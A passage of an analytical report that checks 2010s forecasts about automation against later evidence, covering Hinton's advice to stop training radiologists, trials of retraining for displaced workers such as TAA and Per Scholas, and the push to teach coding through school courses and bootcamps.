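Even with the decline, the Bureau expects more than 500,000 cashier openings a year, because many people leave the job. Shops can therefore cut a tenth of their cashier jobs over eight years with few layoffs. People who would have taken those jobs still had to find other work, but this isn't the hardship for millions that the White House described. Advising a school leaver in 2016 not to plan a career as a cashier would have been reasonable and done little harm.

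### Radiologists

Hinton made the boldest of the three forecasts. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning, the kind of AI behind recent progress in image recognition, would outperform them within five years. The Australian magazine Inside Story gives a fuller quotation, in which he added that it "might be ten years".

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, remembers that nobody on stage objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that software would take over reading scans from his advice about training. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on regulation, insurance and what radiologists do all day. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hinton has since said he was speaking only about image analysis. That narrows the prediction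 but doesn't justify the advice, which was about whole careers.

Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that, on a test, detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By February 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,016 AI devices, 778 of them for radiology.

In a 2022 survey described in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025), 44 percent of 491 respondents were using AI imaging tools on patients. Most of the hospitals with FDA-cleared tools had only one or two. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 55 percent of US hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025. The surveys used different methods, so the 11-point gap is only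 a rough guide to growth, and neither figure measures the share of scans analyzed with AI.

The best evidence on what such software can do comes from a Swedish randomized trial of breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read every Swedish screening mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

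Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported final results in The Lancet for about 106,000 women. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the group screened without it, with the same rate of false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent rarer with AI. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse than screening without AI.

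Lång, Josefsson and colleagues reported interim results on the first 80,000 women in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. They counted 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the comparison group, a labour saving of 44 percent. A radiologist still read every scan. The comparison group averaged 2.08 readings per woman, so a design that keeps one reader could not have cut the work by much more than half. American clinics normally use one reader already, so the same procedure would save them hardly any reading.

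Meanwhile the profession grew. The number of practising US radiologists rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, although population growth absorbed nearly all of the increase. Training places went from 1,090 in 2010 to 1,449 in 2025. A narrower count, of diagnostic radiology alone, reached 1,241 places in 2026, of which hospitals filled 97.6 percent, according to Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?*

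Radiologists' average pay was $520,000 in the figures Mousa cites, 48 percent above 2015, while consumer prices rose by about a third. A later survey cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez put it at $571,000 for 2025. In May 2026 one recruitment site listed 7,469 radiology jobs, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days.

If US hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and taken no new trainees from 2017, they would have trained about 1,200 fewer radiologists a year. Training lasts five or six years, so by a rough calculation the country would have lost the five groups that started between 2017 and 2021, or about 6,000 radiologists, by 2026. That is almost one in six of the 2022 workforce, in a profession that is already short of people. Resuming training in 2026 would have produced no new radiologists until 2031. If Hinton had been right and hospitals had ignored him, some thousands of well-educated doctors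 would have had to move to another specialty. Wrongly stopping training would have been far worse, because patients would have had to wait for the missing doctors.

Hospitals and medical schools ignored him, but the forecast may still have done some damage. Tonie Reincke, a radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez she worries that talk of replacement discourages medical students. Synthesis Health reports that applications have fallen since a peak in 2023, though the decline has many possible causes.

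### Why the jobs survived the machines

Radiology software does less well in hospitals than its test scores suggest. Most models look for one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital the developers did not use. People also behave differently when they work with software. US clinics began using an earlier generation of software to flag suspicious areas on mammograms after the FDA approved it in 1998. In a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted it did 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, specialists using this kind of software found barely half of the cancers, while others reading the same films without it found 68 percent. Many of the doctors using it seemed to assume that unflagged films were clean.

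A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and choosing how to scan each patient. Besides driving, heavy truck drivers inspect the vehicle, secure the load and deal with warehouses, so the White House's figure of 80 to 100 percent looks high.

Radiologists kept their jobs mainly because software did not take over the reading of scans. Having other tasks protects a job less than people often suppose. If software did all of the reading and the number of scans stayed the same, hospitals would need 36 percent fewer radiologist hours. The number of scans would have to grow by 56 percent (1/0.64) to keep everyone busy. Caseloads grew by only 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, so a fifth of radiologists would have been left without work. The 36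 percent may be out of date, since a reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do almost nothing but read scans.

Law and insurance are a large part of the reason software has not replaced radiologists. If a doctor reads the scan, the FDA requires the maker of assistive software to show only that the software matches tools already on sale. Software that works alone must also recognise and reject every image it cannot handle. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Malpractice insurers often exclude diagnoses that software makes by itself, because one faulty program can harm thousands of patients before anyone notices. The maker of IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease without a doctor, addressed the insurance gap by promising to cover damages when clinics use the software as directed. Driverless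 vehicles face a similar problem, and Cruise lost its permit because of one crash.

Cheaper services also attract more customers. Suppose an app finds passengers so quickly that each ride takes 20 percent less of a driver's time. If lower fares and shorter waits raise the number of rides by 50 percent, total driving time rises by a fifth (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). If rides rise by only 10 percent, driving time falls by 12 percent. The Council of Economic Advisers argued that total work grew in ride-hailing but shrank in farming, because people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper. Radiology looked like ride-hailing in the 2000s. When hospitals replaced film with digital images, radiologists at Vancouver General became 98 percent more productive at reading CT scans, and the number of scans of all kinds per insured American rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

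The council used ride-hailing to illustrate what automated vehicles might do, but the comparison doesn't hold because the app automated dispatching, and every extra ride still needed a driver. Growing demand protects workers only while they still do part of the task. A driverless taxi needs almost no human time per ride, so even a tenfold rise in rides would create hardly any driving jobs.

Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine and is more confident about other jobs because radiologists are doing well. That seems too optimistic, because licensing, a payment rule and insurers protect radiologists from being replaced by software, and most workers, including programmers, lack similar protections. Those protections could also weaken. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", though AuntMinnie's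 *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this.

All three forecasts rested on the premise that machines would soon do the central task of the job. Machines now drive some taxi passengers and do the second reading of many Swedish mammograms, but at the till shoppers do the scanning themselves. The premise **partly held**. Hinton's advice was **not adopted**, so its result is **unknown**, though the shortage of radiologists suggests that following it would have been a serious mistake.

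## Retraining workers who lose their jobs

Truck drivers and radiologists kept their jobs, but American employers lay off millions of people every year for other reasons. The Executive Office of the President wanted the government to retrain many more of them. Its economists expected that there would be new jobs, that displaced workers (people whose employer closed, moved or no longer needed their work) would lack the skills for them, and that courses could teach those skills.

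Displaced workers suffer lasting losses. According to *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (2005), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, most of the loss comes from lower pay in the next job rather than from time out of work. Suppose a machinist earning $50,000 a year spends six months out of work, which costs $25,000. If the next job pays 10 percent less, the machinist loses another $50,000 over the following ten years. Unemployment benefits cover only part of the first loss, so training looks like the natural remedy for the second.

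Lower pay after a layoff doesn't prove that a worker lacks skills. A machinist may have lost seniority, a union contract or an unusually generous employer, which retraining can't restore.

### What the White House asked for, and what Congress spent

In 2014 the United States spent 0.1 percent of GDP on training, job search help and similar programmes, while the OECD average was 0.6 percent. The US share was less than half of what it had been 30 years earlier. The largest federal training law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, paid to train only about 175,000 people a year.

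The White House staff proposed raising the law's budget from $3 billion to $18 billion, which would match Germany's spending as a share of GDP. They calculated that the extra $15 billion would retrain 2.5 million more people a year at $6,000 each. That is the maximum, because it assumes that all the new money goes on courses. At the same price, courses for the 175,000 existing trainees cost about $1 billion, only a third of the current budget.

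Congress did not follow this advice. The law's main grants to states rose from about $2.7 billion in fiscal 2016 to about $2.9 billion in fiscal 2024, but consumer prices rose by about 31 percent over the same period, so the grants lost about a sixth of their buying power. Congress also did not pass President Obama's plan for two free years of community college, which the White House had presented as a way for workers to escape automation. Obama's 2014 goal of doubling the number of apprentices within five years was partly met. Registered apprentices rose from about 410,000 to about 630,000, a little over half of the increase he wanted.

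### The national trial of job centre services

The Labor Department already had a large randomized trial of its two main training programmes under way. One serves adults in general and the other displaced workers. Both were then run under the Workforce Investment Act of 1998, which has since been replaced, but they still offer much the same services through local job centres.

Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* reports the 30-month results of an experiment in 28 randomly chosen local areas. Between November 2011 and April 2013, the research firm enrolled about 35,000 job seekers and randomly assigned each to one of three groups. The first group could use the job listings and workshops open to anyone, individual help from staff, and paid training. The second could use all of these except paid training, and the third could use only the open services. The restrictions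 lasted 15 months.

Mathematica found no significant difference in earnings or employment between the first two groups. People earned less while on courses and did not make up the loss within three years, so the training was a net cost to them and to taxpayers over that period. Only 41 percent of the trainees who prepared for a specific occupation found a job in it.

This result is weaker evidence against training than it seems. Half of the first group enrolled in a course, but so did 41 percent of the second group, who paid for it themselves or found other funding. The lottery therefore raised enrollment by only 9 percentage points. If a course had raised each extra trainee's pay by $3,000 a year, the first group's average pay would have risen by $270, less than 2 percent of the roughly $15,000 a year these job seekers earned. The trial could easily have missed an effect of that size, and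 Mathematica calls the result inconclusive.

Individual help did raise earnings. In follow-up surveys, people in the second group earned 20 percent more than people in the third over 30 months, or about $7,100. Government employment records show a gain of 7 percent, or $3,300, over 36 months. The records seem more reliable because they cover the whole sample and don't depend on anyone's memory.

On average, the second group got only 27 more minutes of one-to-one help than the third, though its members also took more skills assessments, attended more workshops and were more likely to finish a course with a credential. The return was still very large for such a small service, which suggests that many job seekers needed advice on which jobs and courses to choose at least as much as they needed a new skill.

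Both services faced poor conditions, as unemployment was about 8 percent in 2012 and many job centres ran out of training money. In a later summary, Mathematica reported that the two programmes serve about 7 million people for about $1.8 billion, or roughly $260 per person.

The Labor Department published the first results on November 8, 2016, the day of the presidential election. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that the report had been ready since May and said it proved the programmes ineffective. The later findings on individual help contradict that claim. Still, White House staff asked for six times the money six weeks after the first results came out, even though the trial had shown no sign that the courses raised earnings.

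### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) gave displaced workers much more help than a job centre could. Under a 1974 law, it served people whose employer had lost business to imports or moved work abroad. Participants got training worth about $10,000 a year for two years on average, plus about $15,000 a year in extended unemployment benefits while they trained. White House staff suggested exploring whether to open the programme to people displaced by automation.

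Nobody has tested TAA with a lottery, but Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used something close to one. When a group of laid-off workers applied, the Labor Department assigned the case to an investigator, who decided whether trade had caused the layoffs. Some investigators were stricter than others, and workers could not choose theirs.

Suppose lenient investigators approve 80 percent of cases and strict ones approve 60 percent, and workers with lenient investigators later earn $1,000 more on average. Of every 100 workers with lenient investigators, 20 got help because of who handled their case, so the gain for each of those 20 is $1,000 divided by 0.2, or $5,000. The method measures the effect on borderline cases, because the choice of investigator makes no difference to a case that anyone would approve.

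Hyman studied about 300,000 workers, using 20 years of earnings records. Workers gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). Hyman attributed about a third of the gain to higher wages and the rest to more time in work. In areas with high unemployment, TAA made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry.

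The gains faded, and by the tenth year the two groups earned the same. Hyman suspected that the skills had gone out of date, because 62 percent of the training programmes were vocational and shorter than a typical college degree, and the gains faded only in states where training was short.

Hyman estimated TAA's annual rate of return at between 0 and 9.1 percent. The low end is zero because a worker who drew training and benefits for two full years cost the government about $50,000, roughly what the worker gained. Hyman considered the range a lower bound, partly because some workers in the approved groups never took up the help, which lowers the measured average gain.

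An earlier Mathematica evaluation of TAA, from 2012, found little benefit. It followed workers for only four years, and many of them spent two or three of those years in class and then looked for work after the 2008 financial crisis. A programme whose benefits come slowly would show little benefit in that time, so the two studies conflict less than they appear to. Mathematica also compared people who had chosen TAA with people who hadn't, and those groups may have differed in ways the data didn't capture.

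Congress let TAA's authority lapse in July 2022, six years after the White House had wanted to widen the programme. Workers already in the programme kept their benefits, but the Labor Department stopped approving new groups. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) lists commitment ahead of speed and agency in its three principles for helping workers adjust to AI. The order makes sense, since a promise of two years' support means little if Congress can let the programme lapse.

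### Training for one industry

Sector-based training produces the best results. These programmes screen applicants, work with employers to prepare them for specific jobs in one industry, and help them find work afterwards. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomized evaluations of eight programmes with 6,465 participants.

| Evaluation | Participants and jobs | Effect on earnings in year 2 | Latest effect |
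|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | Low-income adults in three cities; computer repair, health care, construction, manufacturing | +29 percent | No later follow-up |
| WorkAdvance | Low-income adults at four providers in New York, Tulsa and Ohio; computing, transport, manufacturing and others | +14 percent | +12 percent in year 6 |
| Project Quest | Mostly Hispanic women in San Antonio; health care | Slightly negative, as most were still studying | +15 percent in year 11 |
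| Year Up | Ages 18 to 24, with a six-month internship; computing and finance | +39 percent | +34 percent in year 5 |

These gains are among the largest measured for any US training programme. They came mostly from better-paid jobs. In WorkAdvance, participants earned 13 percent more than the comparison group in the second and third years but worked in only 5 percent more quarters.

The most successful WorkAdvance provider was Per Scholas, a charity in the Bronx that trains people for computer support jobs. Its trainees earned 31 percent more in those two years. The gains at the Ohio and Tulsa providers were 12 and 6 percent, neither distinguishable from chance. The fourth provider, St. Nick's Alliance in Brooklyn, trained people for pest control and cleaning up environmental hazards, and had about zero effect on earnings.

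Pay in the target industry explains much of the difference. All four providers moved people into their chosen field, but at St. Nick's, trainees entered industries that paid about the same as the ones they would have worked in anyway. In Tulsa, trainees most often aimed to become heavy truck drivers, an occupation that kept growing despite the White House's forecast.

### Why these programmes did better

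Screening is part of the reason these programs worked. Depending on the provider, applicants needed reading and maths skills between a sixth-grade and a tenth-grade level, and Per Scholas also required a high school diploma or its equivalent. Providers also required interviews and information sessions, which tended to weed out people who weren't motivated. The lottery took place after the screening, so both groups had passed it and it does not inflate the measured effect. However, the results apply only to people who would pass. Screening also reassures employers, who may otherwise ignore candidates without a degree or the usual work history.

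Programmes learn what to teach from close contact with employers. Per Scholas first taught computer repair, then moved to a wider range of IT skills as demand changed. Employers hired graduates on its recommendation, which helps people who have no contacts in the industry.

Employers often hold back training in skills that rivals could use. Suppose a company spends $5,000 teaching a technician to manage networks, and a rival then hires the technician for $2,000 a year more. The first company has paid for the rival's training, so next time it will probably train nobody. A programme outside the company can provide this training, and a recognised certificate lets the technician prove the skill to any employer. Per Scholas, one such programme, raised the share of people with a relevant certificate from 8 to 54 percent.

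In the national trial, by contrast, access to paid training raised the share of people with a credential by only 5 percentage points, from 24 to 29 percent. If Per Scholas's earnings gain of about $4,900 a year came entirely from its 46 extra certificates per 100 people, each certificate was worth about $10,600 a year. At that value, five extra certificates per 100 people would raise average earnings by about $530 a year, too little for the national trial to detect reliably. Ordinary training seems likely to be worse than Per Scholas's, but the two trials don't prove it.

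Katz and colleagues also asked whether the gains came from help with job hunting rather than from training. Two WorkAdvance providers initially placed half of their participants in jobs before training them. They dropped this approach after poor results. People who enrolled later, nearly all of whom trained first, gained somewhat more, though the difference could be due to chance.

The gains from Per Scholas, like those from TAA, seem to fade after about a decade. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped pay for the later follow-ups, reports in its *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) that participants earned 15 percent more than the comparison group in year 8, 6 percent more in year 9 and 5 percent more in year 10, though the last two differences are not statistically significant. Over the ten years, participants earned about $42,000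 more, and the programme costs about $8,000 per person in 2025 dollars. This is a far better return than TAA's, although TAA also supported people's families while they trained.

### Why the model is hard to expand

Training 2.5 million people a year at Per Scholas's price would cost about $20 billion, close to the $18 billion budget the White House had in mind, so money is not the main obstacle. But the WorkAdvance trial put only about 350 people through the Per Scholas programme in two years, and both trials of Per Scholas took place in the Bronx. A trial at its other sites is still under way.

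The Labor Department tried to spread a similar idea through TechHire, which funded training for technology jobs, and a companion grant programme for working parents. *Three-Year Impacts of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs* (Vermette, Schaberg and Gasper, 2024) reports on a randomized trial of 952 people at five of the 53 programmes. In the third year, 76 percent of those with access to the training worked at some point, compared with 80 percent of the comparison group, and both groups earned about $22,000.

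The results had been just as flat after two years. Gasper, Baier and colleagues (2023) suspected in *Evaluation of the TechHire and Strengthening Working Families Initiative Grant Programs* that the programmes had trouble engaging employers and had only modestly raised the number of people who completed training. The pandemic began just after enrolment ended, but it doesn't seem to explain the results, because employment and earnings fell and recovered in both groups.

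Katz and colleagues list three newer health care programmes, with courses of six to eight months, that also produced no detectable earnings gains in three years. The comparison groups got nearly as much training elsewhere, and the programmes trained people for jobs that paid less than the nursing and similar jobs that Project Quest aimed for. By contrast, a manufacturing programme in Illinois raised earnings by 28 percent. MDRC's *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* (2022) also notes that the approach can work, but that some sector programmes don't raise employment or earnings.

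Expanding the current programmes would also mean accepting people they now turn away, and nobody knows how well those people would do. In *Proactively Developing & Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI*, Lee, Soroushian and colleagues (2025) want Congress to renew the main training law and extend student grants to more short courses, but they concede that the best programmes are difficult to scale and need expensive support services. Year Up's net cost was about $23,000 per person, though its benefits in the first five years were 1.66 times that amount.

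A bigger programme might also start to help its trainees by leaving fewer jobs for other people. In a French experiment that Katz and colleagues describe, young people who got help with their job search took jobs from others, mainly where unemployment was high. This hardly matters when vacancies are plentiful, but in the economy that Ford feared, with too few jobs for everyone, retraining could do little more than change who gets them.

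Almost none of this evidence is about the workers the White House had in mind. The typical Per Scholas applicant was about 31, out of work or badly paid, and starting a career. A 55-year-old who has spent 30 years in one factory has fewer years to recover the cost of a course and a higher previous wage to match. Hyman's study is the best evidence on such workers, and it is also the study in which the cost came closest to the gain.

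### Two national schemes

Britain's Conservative Party promised a National Retraining Scheme in 2017, and that November's budget provided £64 million for digital and construction training. The 2018 budget added £100 million. In July 2019 the government opened the first part, a website called Get Help to Retrain, in the Liverpool area. It was for adults aged 24 and over who had no degree and earned below a set level. It matched their skills to other jobs and pointed them to courses.

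In October 2020, with the website still in testing, the government folded the scheme into a larger National Skills Fund, so take-up was negligible beside a workforce of almost 33 million. At £5,000 a place, roughly the White House's figure, even the full £164 million budget would have trained only about 33,000 people once, or one worker in a thousand. Ministers closed the scheme before anyone could measure its effect on pay or employment. Its failure was therefore one of delivery and is hardly evidence about whether retraining works.

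Singapore's SkillsFuture programme, launched in 2015, reached far more people. From January 2016, every citizen aged 25 or over had a credit of S$500 to spend on approved courses. About 126,000 people used it in the first year and about 285,000 by the end of 2017, a little over a tenth of those eligible. The government has since added more credit, including S$4,000 in 2024 for citizens aged 40 and over, who can spend it only on a narrower list of job-related courses. About 260,000 people used their credits in 2024.

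Fraudulent claims soon followed. In 2017 the authorities told about 4,400 people to repay S$2.2 million that they had claimed for courses they never attended. The same year, a criminal group used shell companies to collect almost S$40 million in course subsidies meant for employers. Those subsidies were separate from the personal credits, but the amount taken was more than a quarter of the maximum that all 285,000 credit users could have spent by then. Payment depended on claims of attendance, which are easy to fake. A programme like Per Scholas, whose reputation with employers depends on each graduate, would be much harder to cheat.

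The effect of Singapore's training credits on earnings is unknown because every eligible citizen got the credit at once, which left no comparison group. Trainees report in surveys that they work better, but that doesn't show whether the credit raised their earnings. The S$500 credit buys a short course and was meant to encourage everyone to keep learning, not to move laid-off workers into new occupations.

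### Can workers exposed to AI retrain?

Most of the trials enrolled people before language models could do much office work. In 2025 Hyman returned to the subject with Benjamin Lahey, Karen Ni and Laura Pilossoph in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, which covers 1.6 million periods of participation in federal job programmes from 2012 to 2023. They compared trainees with similar people who only got job search help. Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI gained from training, though about 25 percent less than those from less exposed occupations.

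Exposed workers who trained for jobs that use AI heavily gained 29 percent less than those who chose more general training. This counts against the popular advice to move towards AI. However, training was not randomly assigned, and the gains came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were severely short of staff. The gains might be smaller in a weak labour market like that of late 2026.

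In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (2026), Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre scored occupations on how well workers could cope with losing their jobs, using factors such as savings, age, transferable skills and local job market. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million highly exposed workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, had low capacity to adapt. If retraining money is scarce, it should probably go to them first. Workers in high-scoring occupations have the means to look for another job, but there may not be one available.

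Employers may not help much with retraining. Lee and colleagues expect them to retrain staff when AI takes over 20 to 30 percent of a job's tasks, but to lose interest when it takes over 70 to 80 percent. It has also become harder to choose what to teach. Graduates of Per Scholas went into computer support and network administration, and AI agents can now do much of that work. Nobody has yet published a trial of training that began after those agents arrived.

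The premise **partly held**. New jobs existed and displaced workers lost pay for years, but the gains from half an hour of advice suggest that missing skills were only part of their problem. Governments **adopted the advice in altered form**: Singapore spent heavily on short courses for everyone, Britain closed its scheme while still testing it, and the United States let its training budget shrink and its most generous programme lapse. The results are **mixed**. A few carefully run sector programmes produced large gains, TAA produced temporary ones, and TechHire produced no detectable gains.

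## Teaching more people to code

The usual advice in the 2010s to people retraining was to choose computing. In *The Robots are NOT Coming*, the economist Jim Stanford (2020) criticised the message that workers with more training, preferably in technical or computer fields, would have their pick of jobs.

In January 2016 President Obama launched Computer Science for All. He asked Congress for $4 billion for states and $100 million for school districts, enough to offer computing to every high school student within five years. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2016) called computing a "new basic" skill and counted more than 600,000 open technology jobs. The White House's December *Fact Sheet* (2016) put the number at half a million, projected that it would more than double within four years, and reported that these jobs paid 50 percent more than the average private-sector job.

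Teaching more people to code could protect them against automation only if employers stayed short of programmers and ordinary people could become programmers. White House staff argued that computing also helps in health care, transport and finance, and they didn't claim that everyone could or should write software for a living. Coding bootcamps, private schools that teach programming in a few months, were the main promoters of the idea that almost anyone could switch careers.

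The two conditions also work against each other. If there are 100 programming jobs and 60 people who can do them, employers bid up pay. If schools train another 60 people, the shortage ends and most of the extra pay that attracted them disappears.

### What schools and colleges did

Congress did not provide the $4 billion. Federal agencies found more than $135 million in existing budgets, and in 2017 President Trump told the Education Department to steer at least $200 million a year of existing grants towards science and computing.

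States were responsible for most of the expansion in computing classes. Liu, Conrad and Blazar (2024) report in *High school computer science impacts college majors and increases earnings* that 4 states required all high schools to offer computing in 2017 and 30 did in 2023. Teachers were hard to find, because people who know computing can usually earn more elsewhere. Most Maryland high schools that offer computing have only one teacher for it.

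The school figures below come from *State of AI + CS Education* (2025) by Code.org, a charity that campaigns for computing lessons. The degree counts come from the National Center for Education Statistics, and the bootcamp counts come from Eggleston's *2020 Coding Bootcamp Market Size Study* (2020).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Public high schools offering computer science | 35 percent (2017–18) | 60 percent (2024–25) |
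| High school students enrolled in it | 5.1 percent (2020–21) | 6.1 percent (2024–25) |
| Computing bachelor's degrees a year | about 55,000 (2014) | about 113,000 (2023) |
| Bootcamp graduates a year | 2,178 (2013) | 24,975 (2020, expected) |

Far fewer students take computing than could take it. About 6.1 percent of high school students enrol each year, so if nobody takes more than one course in four years, about 24 percent ever take one. Enrolment is 10.4 percent in states that require computing for graduation and 5.3 percent elsewhere. The share of schools offering the subject has stopped rising. Langreo (2025) suggests in *How to Get More Students Into Computer Science Classes* that this is partly because only one more state, West Virginia, adopted a graduation requirement in 2025.

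School mandates can't have caused the number of computing degrees to double. Someone who started high school in 2017, when only four states had a mandate, would have finished college in 2025 at the earliest. Students who earned computing degrees before then were probably responding to programmers' pay.

### Did school computing courses raise earnings?

The best evidence comes from Maryland, where high schools introduced computing courses in different years. In *Computer Science for All?* (2024), Liu and colleagues followed 50,507 students at 58 schools. They compared students already enrolled when their school introduced a course, who could not have chosen the school for its computing classes, with earlier students at the same school. They then subtracted the change over the same period at schools that had no course yet.

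Offering a computing course raised the share of students who took one by about 6 percentage points. Taking a course made a student about 5.5 points more likely to earn a computing degree, a large increase given that only 0.4 percent of students without access to a course earned one. By age 24, students whose school had introduced computing were 2.6 points more likely to have a job, and those with jobs earned about 8 percent more.

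The 8 percent earnings gain looks too large. It is an average over all the students at these schools, including the large majority who never took computing. If the 6 in 100 who took a course because of the new offer account for the whole gain, each of them would have to earn about 130 percent more, usually after a single class. Extra degrees don't explain the gain either, since 5.5 percent of 6 percent is only about one more computing graduate for every 300 students. It seems more likely that these schools were improving in other ways, or that chance inflated the estimate. The earnings records also end around 2022, when employers were hiring programmers faster than at any time before or since.

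The effect on degrees is easier to believe, but it doesn't show that anyone can become a programmer. Students in the top quarter for maths were almost three times as likely to take up a new course as those in the bottom quarter, where the effect on degrees was smallest.

### Bootcamps

The *2014 Course Report Survey* (Eggleston and Jones, 2014) found 43 full-time bootcamps in the United States, with an average price of $9,920. By 2020 the average price was $14,142 for about 17 weeks. Eggleston's graduate numbers come from the schools, which tend to be optimistic. They expected about 23,000 graduates in 2019 and produced about 18,000.

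An encouraging early test came in 2016, when the hiring company Triplebyte compared the technical interviews of 100 bootcamp graduates with those of about 150 computer science graduates. It found that the bootcamp graduates had the skills for most junior programming jobs (Fortune, 2016). But the bootcamp group included only people who had finished the course and felt ready to apply for jobs. Many bootcamp students already had a four-year degree (Palmer, 2025, *Have Coding Boot Camps Lost Their Appeal?*), so some of them would have found good jobs without the course.

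Most figures on what happened to graduates came from the companies selling the courses. Gallup's *Finding New Career Paths* (2021), based on interviews with 3,824 graduates, was a joint project with 2U, the company whose bootcamps they had attended. BloomTech, formerly Lambda School, advertised that as many as 86 percent of its graduates found jobs, though its internal figures were closer to 50 percent and sometimes as low as 30 percent. In April 2024 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued an order against the company for deceiving students.

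Even an accurate placement rate can mislead. Suppose 100 people start a course, 70 finish, 50 of those answer a survey, and 43 of the 50 have programming jobs. The school can advertise that 86 percent of the graduates who replied found programming jobs, although it knows of such jobs for only 43 percent of those who started. Neither number shows how many would have found similar jobs without the course.

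The closest randomized evidence comes from charities and grant-funded courses, not commercial bootcamps. Training by the charity Per Scholas raised trainees' pay a lot, while the grant-funded TechHire courses had no detectable effect.

Bootcamps began to fail well before AI could write useful code. At least eight closed or announced closures in the first seven months of 2017, including the pioneers Dev Bootcamp and The Iron Yard, according to Reuters' *Some Coding Boot Camps Stumble in a Crowded Field* (2017). Programmers were in demand that year, so the more likely cause was too many schools competing for students.

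Later closures had more to do with the job market. Momentum Learning in North Carolina, which had placed 400 graduates at 120 companies, closed in 2024 and cited AI as one reason, according to Axios' *Triangle coding bootcamp closes, citing AI* (2024). That December, 2U said it would end its bootcamps, which had produced about 96,000 graduates. Its interim chief, Matt Norden, blamed layoffs after the pandemic hiring boom as well as AI, according to Higher Ed Dive. 2U had also borrowed heavily to buy other education companies and had gone through bankruptcy that summer.

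### What happened to the demand for programmers

Programmers did well for most of the decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.1 million software developers in 2014 and about 1.7 million in 2024, though part of the increase may come from changes in its job categories. In early 2022, the job site Indeed had more than twice as many software vacancies as just before the pandemic.

The White House's forecast of vacancies was too high. The administration expected half a million open jobs to grow to more than a million by the end of 2020, but Code.org counted only about 450,000 in 2022, close to the peak of hiring. Campaigners often compare that number with the roughly 90,000 people who earned computing degrees each year, which makes the shortage look worse than it was. When a developer retires, the employer may hire a replacement from a rival, which then hires from another rival,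 and so on. A chain of ten companies produces ten vacancies but requires only one new graduate.

By early 2025, software vacancies on Indeed had fallen to about a third below their pre-pandemic level. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that 6.1 percent of recent computer science graduates were unemployed in 2023, compared with 3.0 percent of art history graduates.

That comparison was repeated around the world, but it leaves out what kind of jobs the graduates had. About 17 percent of the employed computer science graduates were in jobs that don't need a degree, compared with nearly half of the art historians. Out of every 100 graduates working or looking for work, about 78 of the computer scientists and 52 of the art historians therefore had a job that needs a degree. Computing was still one of the better degrees to have, but it no longer came close to guaranteeing a job.

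The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In February the trading firm Citadel Securities noted that software vacancies on Indeed were 11 percent higher than a year earlier, but still far below their 2022 peak. In March Oracle began layoffs that could reach 20,000 to 30,000 of its 162,000 staff, and in May Meta planned to cut 10 percent of its workforce, according to Broady and colleagues. These cuts cover all kinds of staff, not only programmers.

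### Interest rates, overhiring or AI?

Software vacancies started falling in the spring of 2022, too early for AI to have caused the decline. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until that November.

Interest rates fit the timing much better. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5 percent by mid-2023. Software companies are sensitive to interest rates because they pay developers now for profits that may come years later. A profit of $100 million in ten years is worth about $82 million today at 2 percent interest, but only $56 million at 6 percent, so many projects stop being worth the salaries.

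Technology companies had also hired too many people. Meta grew from about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 to about 87,000 in September 2022, and laid off 11,000 two months later. Beginners suffered most from such layoffs, because they had to compete with experienced programmers for fewer openings.

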